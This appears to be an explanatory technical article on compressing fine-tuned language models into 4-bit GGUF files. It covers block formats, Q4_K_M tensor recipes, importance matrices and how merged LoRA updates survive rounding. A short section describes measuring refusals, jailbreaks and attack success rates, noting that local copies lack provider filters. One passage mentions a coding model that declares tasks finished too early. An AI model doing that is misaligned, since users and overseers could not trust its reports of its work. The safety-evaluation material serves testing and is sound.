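# Quantising fine-tuned language models to 4-bit GGUF for local use: effects on quality and safety behaviour

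## What a 4-bit GGUF copy is and how it differs from the model that was tested

A 4-bit GGUF copy is a compressed version of a language model, stored in a single file and small enough to run on a laptop or one modest server. People who adapt a freely downloadable ("open-weight") model to their own work often make such a copy as the last step before using it. The compression rounds nearly all of the original's numbers to much lower precision. Developers mostly run their quality and safety tests on the original, so a person who uses the copy may well be relying on a version the developer never tested.

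### Weights and precision

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are the numbers the model uses in this calculation, most of them arranged in large matrices. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions. Everything a model has learned, from spelling to politeness, is stored in its weights. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has about 8 billion weights.

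Developers usually distribute weights as 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*), and 16 bits is the common choice for open models. At two bytes per weight, 8 billion weights take up about 16 GB. The llama.cpp *quantize* user guide lists the 16-bit file at 14.96 GiB (16.1 GB), and the whole file has to fit in memory while the model runs. A laptop sold with 16 GB of memory, which in practice means 16 GiB, could just hold the file, but the remaining 1 GiB or so would be too little for the operating system and the conversation. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 GB at the same precision.

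The same guide lists Llama-3.1-8B in the Q4_K_M format at 4.58 GiB (4.9 GB), a little under a third of its 16-bit size. A table in the guide compares this with an "original size" of 32.1 GB, but that is the size at 32 bits per weight. Compared with the usual 16-bit files, the copy is smaller by a factor of 3.3, not 6.5. On the machine used for the guide's figures, the Q4_K_M version generated about 72 tokens a second and the 16-bit model about 29, mainly because the processor must fetch the weights from memory for every new token and the 4-bit weights take up fewer bytes. Prompt processing was slightly slower, at 822 tokens a second against 923 for the 16-bit model.

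### Post-training quantisation, llama.cpp and GGUF

Post-training quantisation means storing a trained model's weights in fewer bits, without further training. A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values chosen for its block. If those values are 0.01 apart (the rounding step), a weight of 0.0371 becomes 0.04. Q4_K_M stores most weights this way and uses more bits for some matrices, for an average of about 5 bits per weight. The *llama.cpp* guide for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, explains that when the model runs, the program expands the codes back into ordinary numbers before calculating with them. This does not restore the precision lost in rounding.

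llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov released in March 2023, does most of this work on personal computers. According to Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, Gerganov first described the goal as running a model in 4 bits on a MacBook and said he had hacked the program together in an evening. His team joined Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in February 2026. The program now offers well over a dozen formats, most of which volunteers developed through code contributions and online discussions. Kurt complains, with some justification, that advice on choosing between them has rested largely on anecdote.

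GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp. The project introduced it in August 2023, according to *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' registry of file formats. One GGUF file holds the weights, the tokenizer (the table used to split text into tokens) and, usually, a chat template, which marks where a user's turn ends and the model's begins. The file is meant to need no others alongside it, according to the specification from ggml, the code library underneath llama.cpp.

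The same specification recommends fields for the parent model and the name of whoever quantised it, but requires only the name of the architecture and a set of technical values. A valid GGUF file can therefore contain no record of where it came from. According to the specification, programs that use the embedded vocabulary may split text less accurately than the original tokenizer does, so a copy can also differ from its original for reasons unrelated to rounding.

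A build, in what follows, means one particular quantised file, made from one particular model with one method and its settings.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and merging

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller and narrower set of examples. For example, a company that sells home routers might want a model to answer customers in its own style and about its own products. It might also want to run the model on its own server, because the conversations contain addresses and payment details. The company could start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of the model that Meta trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and fine-tune it on past support chats.

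Full fine-tuning would adjust all 8 billion weights. The company uses a LoRA adapter instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained only a small pair of matrices, B and A, beside each weight matrix W that they wanted to change. The adapted matrix is

W′ = W + sBA

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is small, say 16. The scale *s* equals α/*r*, where α is a constant that the trainer sets. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

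Adapters are much smaller than the weights they modify. One of the square matrices in Llama-3.1-8B measures 4,096 by 4,096 and holds 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each fine-tune from 350 GB to 35 MB.

The company can keep the adapter as a separate file and load it with the base model, or it can merge the two by computing W + sBA once and storing the sum as an ordinary model. Hu and colleagues count merging among the method's advantages because the merged model has the same speed and size as the base model. But the software then rounds the merged weights, and the adapter's contribution to a given weight may be smaller than a rounding step.

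### Refusal and the terms for measuring it

If a customer asks the router company's model how to break into a neighbour's network, the model should refuse. Meta trained the Instruct model until a refusal became the probable continuation of such a request. The model generates that refusal token by token from the same weights that produce its advice on cables, with no separate component for refusals. Any change to the weights can therefore make refusals more or less likely.

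A provider that serves a model over the internet can scan prompts and answers with separate software, monitor for abuse and close accounts. These safeguards run on the provider's servers and are not included in the downloaded weights. Decoding settings are also separate from the weights. They control how the program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. A higher temperature, for instance, makes it pick improbable tokens more often. *Q-resafe* (2025), a paper on the safety of quantised models, distinguishes changes to decoding from changes to weights. Anyone running a local copy can make both kinds of change.

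Four terms recur in the research on how such copies behave.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | The share of harmful test requests that a model declines | The support model declines 90 of 100 harmful requests, a rate of 90% |
| Attack success rate | The share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils | It fulfils 7 of the same 100, a rate of 7% |
| Over-refusal | Declining a harmless request, often because its wording resembles a harmful one | It declines to explain how to "kill" a frozen app |
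| Perplexity | A measure of how improbable a given text is under the model; lower is better | It gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, so the perplexity is 4 |

The two rates don't have to add up to 100%. In the example, three answers neither refused nor gave real help, perhaps because they were garbled. The rates also depend on the requests used, so a rate from plain requests can't be compared with one from jailbreaks, even for the same build. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses, among other sets, 939 instructions that a model should refuse, and defines the attack success rate as the proportion of harmful responses to them. Other tests use jailbreaks, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes as adversarial prompts meant to get round a model's refusals.

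Perplexity has an exact definition. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token on the basis of those before it,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

Qwen's guide recommends perplexity mostly for comparisons, such as between a quantised build and its 16-bit original on the same text. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and needs no human judge. But it is usually measured on encyclopaedia articles, and this does not measure whether a model refuses requests.

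### From fine-tune to local copy

The router company goes through six steps.

1. It fine-tunes, which produces a LoRA adapter.
2. It merges the adapter into the base weights and saves a 16-bit model.
3. It converts that model to GGUF with `convert_hf_to_gguf.py`, a script that comes with llama.cpp. The file still has 16 bits per weight. For models whose developers trained them in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wide range, Qwen's guide suggests keeping that format here.
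4. It quantises the GGUF file with `llama-quantize`, naming Q4_K_M as the target. The guide from llama.cpp warns against starting from a file that someone has already quantised, since a second rounding can severely reduce quality.
5. It tests the 4-bit build, ideally against the 16-bit file from step 3.
6. It runs the build on its server.

Steps 3 and 4 take one command each. The sixth works perfectly well without the fifth, which makes testing an easy step to skip.

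The model's behaviour can change at three points in this process. Fine-tuning changes the weights deliberately, but training on a few thousand compliant support answers may also weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Rounding then changes nearly every weight slightly to make the file smaller. Moving off the provider's service leaves the weights unchanged but removes the provider's filters and monitoring. A company that tried Llama on a hosted service and then compared its finished copy with what it remembered could not tell which of these caused a difference. Keeping the intermediate 16-bit file would let it separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of rounding.

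### Who makes the copy

The router company makes its own build, but many people download one. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) describes post-training quantisation as part of the default route for local models. *Offline AI Modules* (2026), a design for offline voice assistants, recommends Q4_K_M as the default for community use on ordinary processors.

People often download builds from someone other than the model's developer. Qwen publishes some builds itself and tells users to look for others in the community. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which used records up to August 2025, found that three groups specialising in repackaging other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads on Hugging Face. That count includes image models, so the share for text models alone could be quite different. *The ATOM Report* (2026),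 which tracks the use of open language models, says re-uploads in GGUF and similar local formats are especially common for small, popular models, which are the ones that fit on a laptop.

Different publishers' GGUF files of the same model are rarely identical, even when the format label is the same. Wang and Buyya (2026), in *EvoCache*, audited the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 100 most popular models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. The audit found 738 groups in which different publishers offered the same model in the same format, and in 724 of them (98.1%) no two publishers had an identical file. Wang and Buyya also compared pairs of small models, with about 1 billion weights or fewer, and found two main reasons for the differences. Some publishers had used different calibration text, which is sample text that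 helps the software decide which weights to round most carefully, or none at all. Some had also given certain matrices more or fewer bits. Many of these differences may be harmless, but a safety test of one publisher's Q4_K_M file is only indirect evidence about another's.

The files are only one part of the set-up. Gerganov, quoted in March by Willison (2026), described a long chain of components between the user's typing and the model's answer, with different parties responsible for different components. He thought it very likely that whatever a user observes is still subtly broken somewhere along that chain. He was explaining why local models often disappoint as coding agents, but the router company has the same chain. If its 4-bit copy starts giving odd answers, it is as reasonable to suspect a faulty chat template first as it is to suspect the rounding.

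## How Q4_K_M stores a weight in about five bits

A single block of weights is enough to show most of what happens to a model when someone quantises it.

### One block of 32 weights

Among 32 neighbouring weights from one row of a matrix, the smallest might be −0.12 and the largest 0.18. If the lowest of the 16 codes, 0, stands for −0.12 and the highest, 15, for 0.18, the 15 steps between them span 0.30, so each step is 0.02. A weight of 0.053 is 0.173 above the minimum, or 8.65 steps, which the software rounds to 9 and stores. Code 9 decodes to 9 × 0.02 − 0.12 = 0.06, an error of 0.007.

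This is the older llama.cpp format Q4_1. In Kurt's notation, each block of 32 has a scale *s* (the rounding step) and an offset *m*, each weight has a code *q*ᵢ, and the decoded weight is

v̂ᵢ = *s* *q*ᵢ + *m*,  with *q*ᵢ from 0 to 15

Q4_0 is simpler. It has a scale and no offset, and its codes run from −8 to 7:

v̂ᵢ = *s* *q*ᵢ

Q4_0 has no offset, so its levels must be spread roughly evenly around zero. For the block above they must cover about −0.18 to 0.18, although no weight is below −0.12, so some of the 16 levels go unused and the step grows to about 0.024. The weight of 0.053 becomes 0.048, which happens to be slightly closer than the Q4_1 value, but Q4_0 is less accurate over many weights.

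How much worse follows from a standard approximation. Inside the range, the error on a weight is about equally likely to fall anywhere between minus half a step and plus half a step. Its mean is then zero and its variance is

Var(*e*) ≈ Δ²/12

where Δ is the step. A step of 0.02 gives a typical error (the square root of the variance) of 0.0058, and a step of 0.024 gives 0.0069. An extra bit per code roughly halves the step and so cuts the variance to about a quarter.

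Blocks are small to limit the effect of an unusual weight. If one of the 32 weights were 0.90, the range would grow to 1.02 and the step to 0.068, and 0.053 would become 0.084. The block's other weights would be stored less precisely, but other blocks wouldn't be affected. If llama.cpp used a single scale for a matrix of 16.8 million weights, the largest weight would set the step for all of them.

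### Q4_K

Smaller blocks need more storage per weight because each block has its own scale. In Q4_0, 32 weights share a 16-bit scale, which adds half a bit per weight for a total of 4.5 bits. Q4_1 also stores a 16-bit offset for each block, bringing the total to 5 bits. Iwan Kawrakow's 2023 llama.cpp change, *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*, introduced the "k-quant" formats, which reduce this overhead by quantising the scales as well as the weights.

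Q4_K, the 4-bit member of the family, groups 256 weights into a super-block with eight sub-blocks of 32. Each sub-block has a scale and a minimum, both stored as 6-bit whole numbers from 0 to 63. Two 16-bit numbers for the whole super-block convert them to real sizes. The documentation for C-Kernel-Engine, another program that reads these blocks, gives the decoding formula:

*w* = *q* × (*d* × *sc*) − (*dmin* × *mn*)

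Here *q* is the weight's 4-bit code, *sc* and *mn* are the scale and minimum of its sub-block, and *d* and *dmin* are the two shared numbers. The documentation lists adding the last term instead of subtracting it as a common bug. This would produce wrong weights even from a good file.

Suppose the block from the example is one of the eight sub-blocks, and that *d* is 0.0006 and *dmin* is 0.0025. The ideal step of 0.02 is 33.3 times *d*, so *sc* is rounded to 33 and the actual step is 0.0198. The minimum of −0.12 is stored exactly, because *mn* is 48 and 48 times *dmin* is 0.12. The weight of 0.053 still gets code 9, which now decodes to 0.0582. The largest weight, 0.18, decodes to 0.177. Rounding the scale therefore shifts the levels of a sub-block slightly, in addition to the rounding of each weight.

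Modular's *block_Q4_K*, a description of the format for programmers, lists 128 bytes of codes, 12 bytes of packed scales and minimums, and two 16-bit numbers. In bits:

| Part of a super-block | Bits |
|---|---|
| 256 codes of 4 bits | 1,024 |
| 8 scales and 8 minimums of 6 bits | 96 |
| 2 shared numbers of 16 bits | 32 |
| Total | 1,152 |

Dividing 1,152 bits by 256 weights gives 4.5 bits per weight, the figure in *Explanation of the new k-quant methods*. Q4_K therefore takes the same space as Q4_0, even though it also stores a minimum for each sub-block.

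Besides the stored weights, llama.cpp rounds some values while the model runs, without changing the file. Kurt notes that some of its routines temporarily convert activations, the intermediate numbers that pass through the model, to 8 bits.

### Which tensors get more bits

Q4_K is a format for storing one tensor, llama.cpp's word for a matrix or other array of numbers in the model. Q4_K_M is a scheme for a whole file that stores most tensors in Q4_K and some in Q6_K, a 6-bit format that takes 6.5625 bits per weight including its scales. According to Qwen's guide, a suitable mixture of this kind gives much lower error for slightly more bits per weight.

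The recipe is in the source code, in llama.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*. For an ordinary Llama-type model, it assigns Q6_K to three sets of weights:

- `output.weight`, the matrix that turns the model's final internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary
- `attn_v`, the "value" matrix in the attention part of a layer, which carries information over from earlier tokens, in about half the layers
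- `ffn_down`, the last matrix in the feed-forward part of a layer, in the same half of the layers

The chosen layers are the first eighth, the last eighth and every third one in between. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, these are layers 0 to 3, layers 28 to 31 and every third layer from 6 to 27, for a total of 16. The small normalisation tensors, which rescale activations between steps, stay unquantised.

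According to a comment in the code, value-type tensors are more sensitive to quantisation. Storing them at higher precision also takes little extra space. Of the tensors that get Q6_K in Llama-3.1-8B, the `attn_v` matrices hold only 0.8% of the model's weights, compared with 11.7% for the `ffn_down` matrices and 6.5% for `output.weight`. Using Q6_K everywhere would take more disk space and slow the model down. In Kawrakow's original tests, Q6_K ran about 40% slower than Q4_K on a processor because the program had to fetch about 44% more data from memory.

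The recipe sets each tensor's quantisation type by the tensor's name, its layer number and a few facts about the architecture, not by the values of the weights. If a fine-tune put most of its changes into the `attn_q` matrices, for example, those matrices would still be stored in 4 bits.

llama.cpp treats some architectures differently. If a model stores the query, key and value matrices as one tensor, that tensor gets Q6_K in the chosen half of the layers and Q4_K in the rest. In models with eight experts (parallel feed-forward blocks, of which only some run for each token), the key and value matrices are stored at 8 bits. Q4_K and Q6_K both need rows whose length is a multiple of 256 weights. For tensors with other row lengths, llama.cpp replaces Q4_K with Q5_0, at 5.5 bits per weight, and Q6_K with the 8-bit Q8_0.

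The fallback can make a file much larger. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists the exact sizes of the files it used, including two Q4_K_M files from the publisher Unsloth. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B takes 22.1 GB, while Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B has fewer weights but takes 24.6 GB, or more than 6 bits per weight. The fallback is the likely cause, because many of the Nemotron model's rows have 2,688 weights, which isn't a multiple of 256.

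### Why the published figures disagree

Published figures for Q4_K_M range from 4.5 to 5.0 bits per weight. Kurt's description of the format gives about 4.5, but the same paper reports that the file is 69.41% smaller than the 16-bit original, which implies 4.89 bits per weight (16 × (1 − 0.6941)). The llama.cpp guide gives 4.8944 for the same model. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, reports 5.00 for models with about 3 billion weights.

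The recipe accounts for nearly all of this. In Llama-3.1-8B, 19.1% of the weights are in Q6_K and almost all the rest are in Q4_K, so the average is

0.191 × 6.5625 + 0.809 × 4.5 ≈ 4.89

Kurt's figure of 4.5 bits per weight covers Q4_K alone, without the Q6_K tensors. The paper gives a nominal 4.2 bits for Q4_K_S, a smaller variant, which can't be right for a format built mainly from 4.5-bit blocks. Measured sizes are more reliable, and the one for Q4_K_S implies 4.67 bits.

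Small models come out higher because of their vocabulary. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B use one matrix both for the token embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers) and for the output. llama.cpp stores a shared matrix at the output's precision, so it goes to Q6_K. With a vocabulary of well over 100,000 tokens, this matrix is a large part of a 3-billion-weight model. The same calculation for four models, using their published dimensions, gives:

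| Model | Share of weights in Q6_K | Calculated bits per weight | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.6% | 4.84 | 4.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.1% | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.5% | 4.99 | 5.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.6% | 5.01 | 5.00 |

The reported figure for Llama 2 comes from an older version of the llama.cpp guide, and Kaya gives a single figure for both 3B models. "About five bits" is a fair summary for models of this size and type. If a file averages far from five bits per weight, as the Nemotron file does, it is worth checking which types its tensors have.

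### File size and memory

Kurt's 16-bit GGUF file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 15,317 MiB. A reduction of 69.41% leaves

15,317 × 0.3059 ≈ 4,685 MiB

or 4.58 GiB. The router company's merged model has exactly the same dimensions, so its Q4_K_M build will be the same size to within a few megabytes of metadata. At a flat 4.5 bits per weight the estimate would have been about 4,308 MiB, nearly 400 MiB too low.

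The program needs memory for the conversation as well. For every token in the context, it keeps two lists of numbers per layer, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and in each of them the keys and the values take 1,024 numbers apiece. At 16 bits per number, llama.cpp's default, this comes to

2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

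or 128 KiB per token. A context of 8,192 tokens takes 1 GiB, and the total is then about 5.6 GiB plus some working space. That fits comfortably on a laptop with 16 GiB. The model's full context of 131,072 tokens would take 16 GiB for the keys and values alone, more than three times as much as the weights.

Quantising the weights does not shrink this store. llama.cpp has separate settings for keeping keys and values at lower precision, which introduces further rounding. If a company tests its build with one setting and runs it with another, comparing the GGUF files will not reveal the difference. On a server, the store also grows with the number of simultaneous conversations. Ten customers with 8,192 tokens each need 10 GiB in total, so memory for context could matter more to the router company than the choice between Q4_K_M and a slightly larger format.

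### The importance matrix

In the worked example every error counted equally. But an error matters more if the model multiplies that weight by large inputs. A row of a matrix computes a sum of weights times inputs, Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ. If rounding changes each weight by *e*ⱼ, the sum changes by Σ *e*ⱼ*x*ⱼ. Assuming that the inputs are roughly uncorrelated and average zero, the expected square of that change is

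Σ *e*ⱼ² E[*x*ⱼ²]

where E[*x*ⱼ²] is the average of the squared input in column *j*. If the inputs in one column are typically 2 and those in another 0.2, the same rounding error does 100 times as much damage (in squared terms) in the first.

An importance matrix, or imatrix, is a file containing the mean squared input for each column of each weight matrix. A program called `llama-imatrix` records these averages while running the 16-bit model over a calibration text. `llama-quantize` then uses them to pick the scale and minimum of each sub-block. It can try several placements of the levels and keep the one with the smallest weighted error, even if the lowest and highest levels don't fall exactly on the smallest and largest weights. This may leave a large error in an unimportant weight at the edge of the range so that an important one lands close to a level.

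Using an imatrix doesn't change the file size, because every weight still gets a 4-bit code. *qwen3 4b lowram bench*, a user's page on Hugging Face, is therefore misleading when it says an imatrix lets the quantiser use its bits where they matter, but its measurements are useful. For Qwen3-4B, the imatrix helped slightly at 4 bits and much more at 3. Q4_K_M raised perplexity over the 16-bit model by 0.30 without an imatrix and by 0.25 with one, while the 3-bit Q3_K_M raised it by 2.23 without and 1.39 with. These results come from one person's test of one model, and the calibration text came from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. If the test text came from the same collection, as is common, the figures may overstate the benefit of the imatrix.

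The llama.cpp guide highly recommends using an importance matrix but leaves the choice of calibration text to the user. This choice matters because encyclopaedia articles produce different activations from a customer's half-sentences about a blinking red light. The router company could reasonably mix general text with some of its support chats, including the markers from its chat template. It should keep its test prompts out of the calibration text, or the test results will look better than they should.

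### Why two files called Q4_K_M can differ

The imatrix is one reason the audit of popular GGUF repositories found so few identical files. With the standard Q4_K_M recipe, an imatrix does not change the tensor types, so two files can have the same size and the same type for every tensor but contain different codes.

Publishers can also change the mix. In `llama-quantize`, the `--tensor-type` option sets the type of any tensor by name, and `--pure` turns the mix off. The label doesn't have to show either change. Unsloth marks some of its files "UD" to show that it chose the precision of each tensor itself, but *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* lists such files for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 as Q4_K_M, the same type as the standard files.

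The contents of a Q4_K_M file also depend on the version of the software that made it. On 6 February 2024, Kawrakow, writing on GitHub as ikawrakow (2024), merged a change described as "Q4_K: slightly better quantization". It altered how the software chose the numbers but not the file format. Files made before and after the change can therefore differ, even with the same model and command.

Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) report in *Saying, Not Knowing* that Ollama, a program for downloading and running local models, fetches a Q4_K_M file by default for Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. When they tested whether quantised models could still define rare English words, Ollama's and Unsloth's builds of the same model gave different results. They conclude that people should validate each file separately.

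### Making the build

The router company starts with a folder that holds its merged 16-bit model and tokenizer. Three commands produce the build:

```bash
# 1. Convert to GGUF, still at 16 bits per weight
python3 convert_hf_to_gguf.py ./router-merged/ --outtype bf16 --outfile router-bf16.gguf

# 2. Measure the importance of each column on a calibration text
./llama-imatrix -m router-bf16.gguf -f calibration.txt -o router-imatrix.gguf

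# 3. Quantise
./llama-quantize --imatrix router-imatrix.gguf router-bf16.gguf router-Q4_K_M.gguf Q4_K_M
```

The second command is optional and usually the slowest, because it runs the full 16-bit model over the whole text. Someone who skips it also leaves out the `--imatrix` option in the third command. The computer needs disk space for the original folder, the 16-bit GGUF file and the finished build at the same time, about 37 GB for an 8B model.

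`llama-quantize` prints the type it assigns to each tensor, so its output shows what "Q4_K_M" meant for this file. The company should save that output with the calibration text, the imatrix file and the llama.cpp version number. With these and the 16-bit file, it can later repeat the build or change one setting and see the effect.

If the build is worse than expected, two flags are worth trying before moving to a larger format, though both increase the file size. `--leave-output-tensor` keeps the output matrix unquantised, and `--tensor-type` can raise the precision of a suspect group of tensors, for example with `--tensor-type attn_q=q6_k`. GGUF-my-repo, a web tool on Hugging Face, makes builds without any local set-up, but a company that fine-tuned on private support chats may not want to upload the model.

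### Other 4-bit formats

Models on Hugging Face come in several other 4-bit versions. Some are named after the method for choosing the codes (GPTQ and AWQ), and others after the set of values the codes can stand for (NF4, MXFP4 and NVFP4).

GPTQ rounds a matrix a few columns at a time. After each group, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far, using calibration text to work out the adjustments. AWQ uses calibration text to find the columns that meet large activations. It scales those columns up before rounding and divides the corresponding inputs by the same factor, which shrinks the error relative to the weights. The imatrix addresses the same problem in a different way. Kaya made AWQ and GPTQ builds with mlx-lm, a package for Apple computers. Both builds had the same file format and size, 4.50 bits per weight, as the package's plain rounding produces,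 so builds of equal size can evidently contain quite different errors.

NF4 places its 16 levels unevenly, close together near zero and further apart at the extremes, because trained weights roughly follow a bell curve. People mostly encounter it in QLoRA, a fine-tuning technique that trains a LoRA adapter on top of a base model stored in 4 bits.

MXFP4 codes are 4-bit floating-point numbers with the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two, so each weight takes 4.25 bits in total. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses the same values in blocks of 16 with a more finely graded scale, and takes about 4.5 bits per weight. Recent Nvidia chips can calculate directly with both formats. llama.cpp has an MXFP4 recipe for mixture-of-experts models that stores the experts' matrices in MXFP4 and nearly everything else in Q8_0.

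### Quantisation-aware training

All of the methods above start from a finished model. Quantisation-aware training instead rounds the weights during training, so the model makes its predictions with the rounded values. The training software keeps the full-precision weights and updates those, ignoring the rounding when it works out the direction of each update. Over many steps the weights settle at values that still work well after rounding.

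Google released Gemma 3 in this form in April 2025, with GGUF files in Q4_0. OpenAI did the later training of its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, with the experts' weights in MXFP4, and GGUF versions can keep those weights unchanged. In both cases the developer prepared the model for one particular format. Converting the Gemma model to Q4_K_M rounds its weights to different levels and may lose part of the benefit. Ordinary fine-tuning could have the same effect if the router company started from such a model, because it would move the weights without regard to the rounding levels.

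## Merging a fine-tuned adapter before quantising

The router company now has the base weights W and a trained adapter, whose product sBA it wants to add to them. If Q stands for rounding to 4 bits, it has three options:

- merge at high precision and round the sum, which gives Q(W + sBA)
- round only the base and load the adapter beside it, which gives Q(W) + sBA
- apply the rounding during training too, so that the adapter already suits Q(W + sBA) when training ends

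Merging at high precision is the sensible default for a Q4_K_M build, because the standard tools support it and it produces a single file. But rounding can erase a very small update, and none of the tools warns the user when this happens.

### Merging at high precision

PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, does the merge in one call:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer
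from peft import PeftModel

name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct"
base = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, dtype=torch.float32)
merged = PeftModel.from_pretrained(base, "./router-adapter").merge_and_unload()
merged.save_pretrained("./router-merged")
AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name).save_pretrained("./router-merged")
```

Older versions of the transformers library call the `dtype` setting `torch_dtype`. If training added tokens or changed the chat template, the company should save the tokenizer from the training run instead.

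The company then converts the folder to GGUF with `--outtype f32` and quantises as before. For an 8B model, the merge needs about 32 GB of memory, and the folder and the GGUF file each take about 32 GB of disk space.

Merging in BF16 (bfloat16) would halve those figures, but BF16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. Near 0.18 the gap is 0.00098. If the adapter adds 0.0004 to a weight of 0.18, the change is less than half a gap, so the sum rounds back to the old value and the update is lost. Near 0.053 the gap is only 0.00024, and the same update moves the weight by two steps. Float16 has gaps eight times finer than BF16 for weights of ordinary size, so it is a reasonable compromise when there isn't enough memory to merge in 32-bit.

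A merge that loses part of the update produces no error message. The file loads and the model answers fluently, but more like the base model than the fine-tuned one.

### What rounding does to a small update

This example uses arithmetic, not measurements, to show when 4-bit rounding erases an update. It assumes that the rounding step is 0.02, that every weight gets the same update of 0.0004 (one fiftieth of a step), and that the rounding levels don't change.

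Suppose first that the base weights already lie on the grid, as they do if the base has been quantised before. A weight of 0.06 becomes 0.0604, and the nearest level is still 0.06. The same happens to every other weight, so the update vanishes. It would have to exceed 0.01, half a step, to have any effect.

Now suppose that the base weights lie evenly between grid points, as the weights of an ordinary 16-bit model roughly do. Most of them still round to the same level as before. But a weight of 0.0698, which used to round down to 0.06, becomes 0.0702 and rounds up to 0.08. This happens to any weight less than 0.0004 below a midpoint, and the share of such weights is

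0.0004 / 0.02 = 2%

Those weights move by a full step of 0.02 and the other 98% don't move at all. The average change is 2% of 0.02, or 0.0004, which is exactly the update. The individual changes are very uneven, though, with a standard deviation of

√(0.0004 × (0.02 − 0.0004)) = 0.0028

or seven times the update.

How much this noise matters depends on how many weights contribute to the same output. In a row of 4,096 weights, about 82 move. If every input has size 1 and a sign that makes the updates add up, the intended change in the row's output is 4,096 × 0.0004 = 1.64 and the noise is √4,096 × 0.0028 = 0.18, so the update is largely preserved. If the update were 100 times smaller, fewer than one weight per row would move on average, and the noise would be as large as the intended change.

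In practice the updates differ from weight to weight, and `llama-quantize` recalculates the scale and minimum of each sub-block, so the levels can shift slightly after a merge. The calculation also doesn't determine how the model will behave, which depends on which weights move and how well the model tolerates noise in them.

### Training through the rounding

A merge saved in BF16 is an on-grid case because the base weights are already BF16 numbers. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured the loss for a model released by their company, Abacus.AI. They fine-tuned Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5, which has 120 billion weights, on 1,590 successful coding sessions. They kept the update tiny because they wanted to correct small mistakes, such as declaring a task finished too early, without disturbing the model's reasoning.

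The median intended change to a weight was 1.5% of a BF16 step, and only 2.6% of the adapted weights changed after rounding. The change that remained had 34% of the intended update's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), but it pointed in a rather different direction, so only about 9% of the intended update remained along its original direction. Merging the same adapter into Nvidia's low-precision release, which stores some matrices in 8-bit FP8 and others in 4-bit NVFP4, preserved 7% of the norm and changed none of the codes in the 4-bit matrices.

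Larger updates lost a smaller share of their norm. In BF16, the share that survived rose from 7% after five training steps to 34% at the released checkpoint and 38% at the end of training. Most fine-tunes change the weights far more than this one did, so 34% is not typical.

The proposed remedy, merge-aware fine-tuning, rounds W + sBA to the storage format at every training step and computes the loss with the rounded weights. As in quantisation-aware training, the software ignores the rounding when computing updates to A and B. The method trains the part of sBA that survives rounding, but doesn't increase how much survives. The comparison was a plain LoRA adapter trained with the same data, order, seed and objective, and merged at the same step.

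| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Base, Nvidia's figures | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| Base, run by Abacus.AI | 63.3 | – |
| Plain LoRA, merged | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| Merge-aware fine-tuning | 69.1 | 72.3 |

Both benchmarks test a model on software tasks. The two merged adapters had lost almost the same share of their updates, but the plain adapter scored about the same as the base model.

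Sandha and colleagues' comparison has no score for the plain adapter before merging, so it does not fully support their conclusion that the adapter lost most of its gain in the merge. The merge-aware run also simulated the serving program's 8-bit rounding of attention values, which the plain run did not. In tests on a smaller model, leaving out that simulation alone removed more than half of the adapter's gain. Weight rounding may therefore explain only part of the difference between the runs.

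Training can also stall without an obvious sign. In one run, the team used a single learning rate for all formats. The adapter kept growing, but the rounded weights hardly changed, and the loss stayed at the base model's value. They fixed this by raising the learning rate fourfold for the FP8 matrices and leaving it unchanged for the 4-bit ones.

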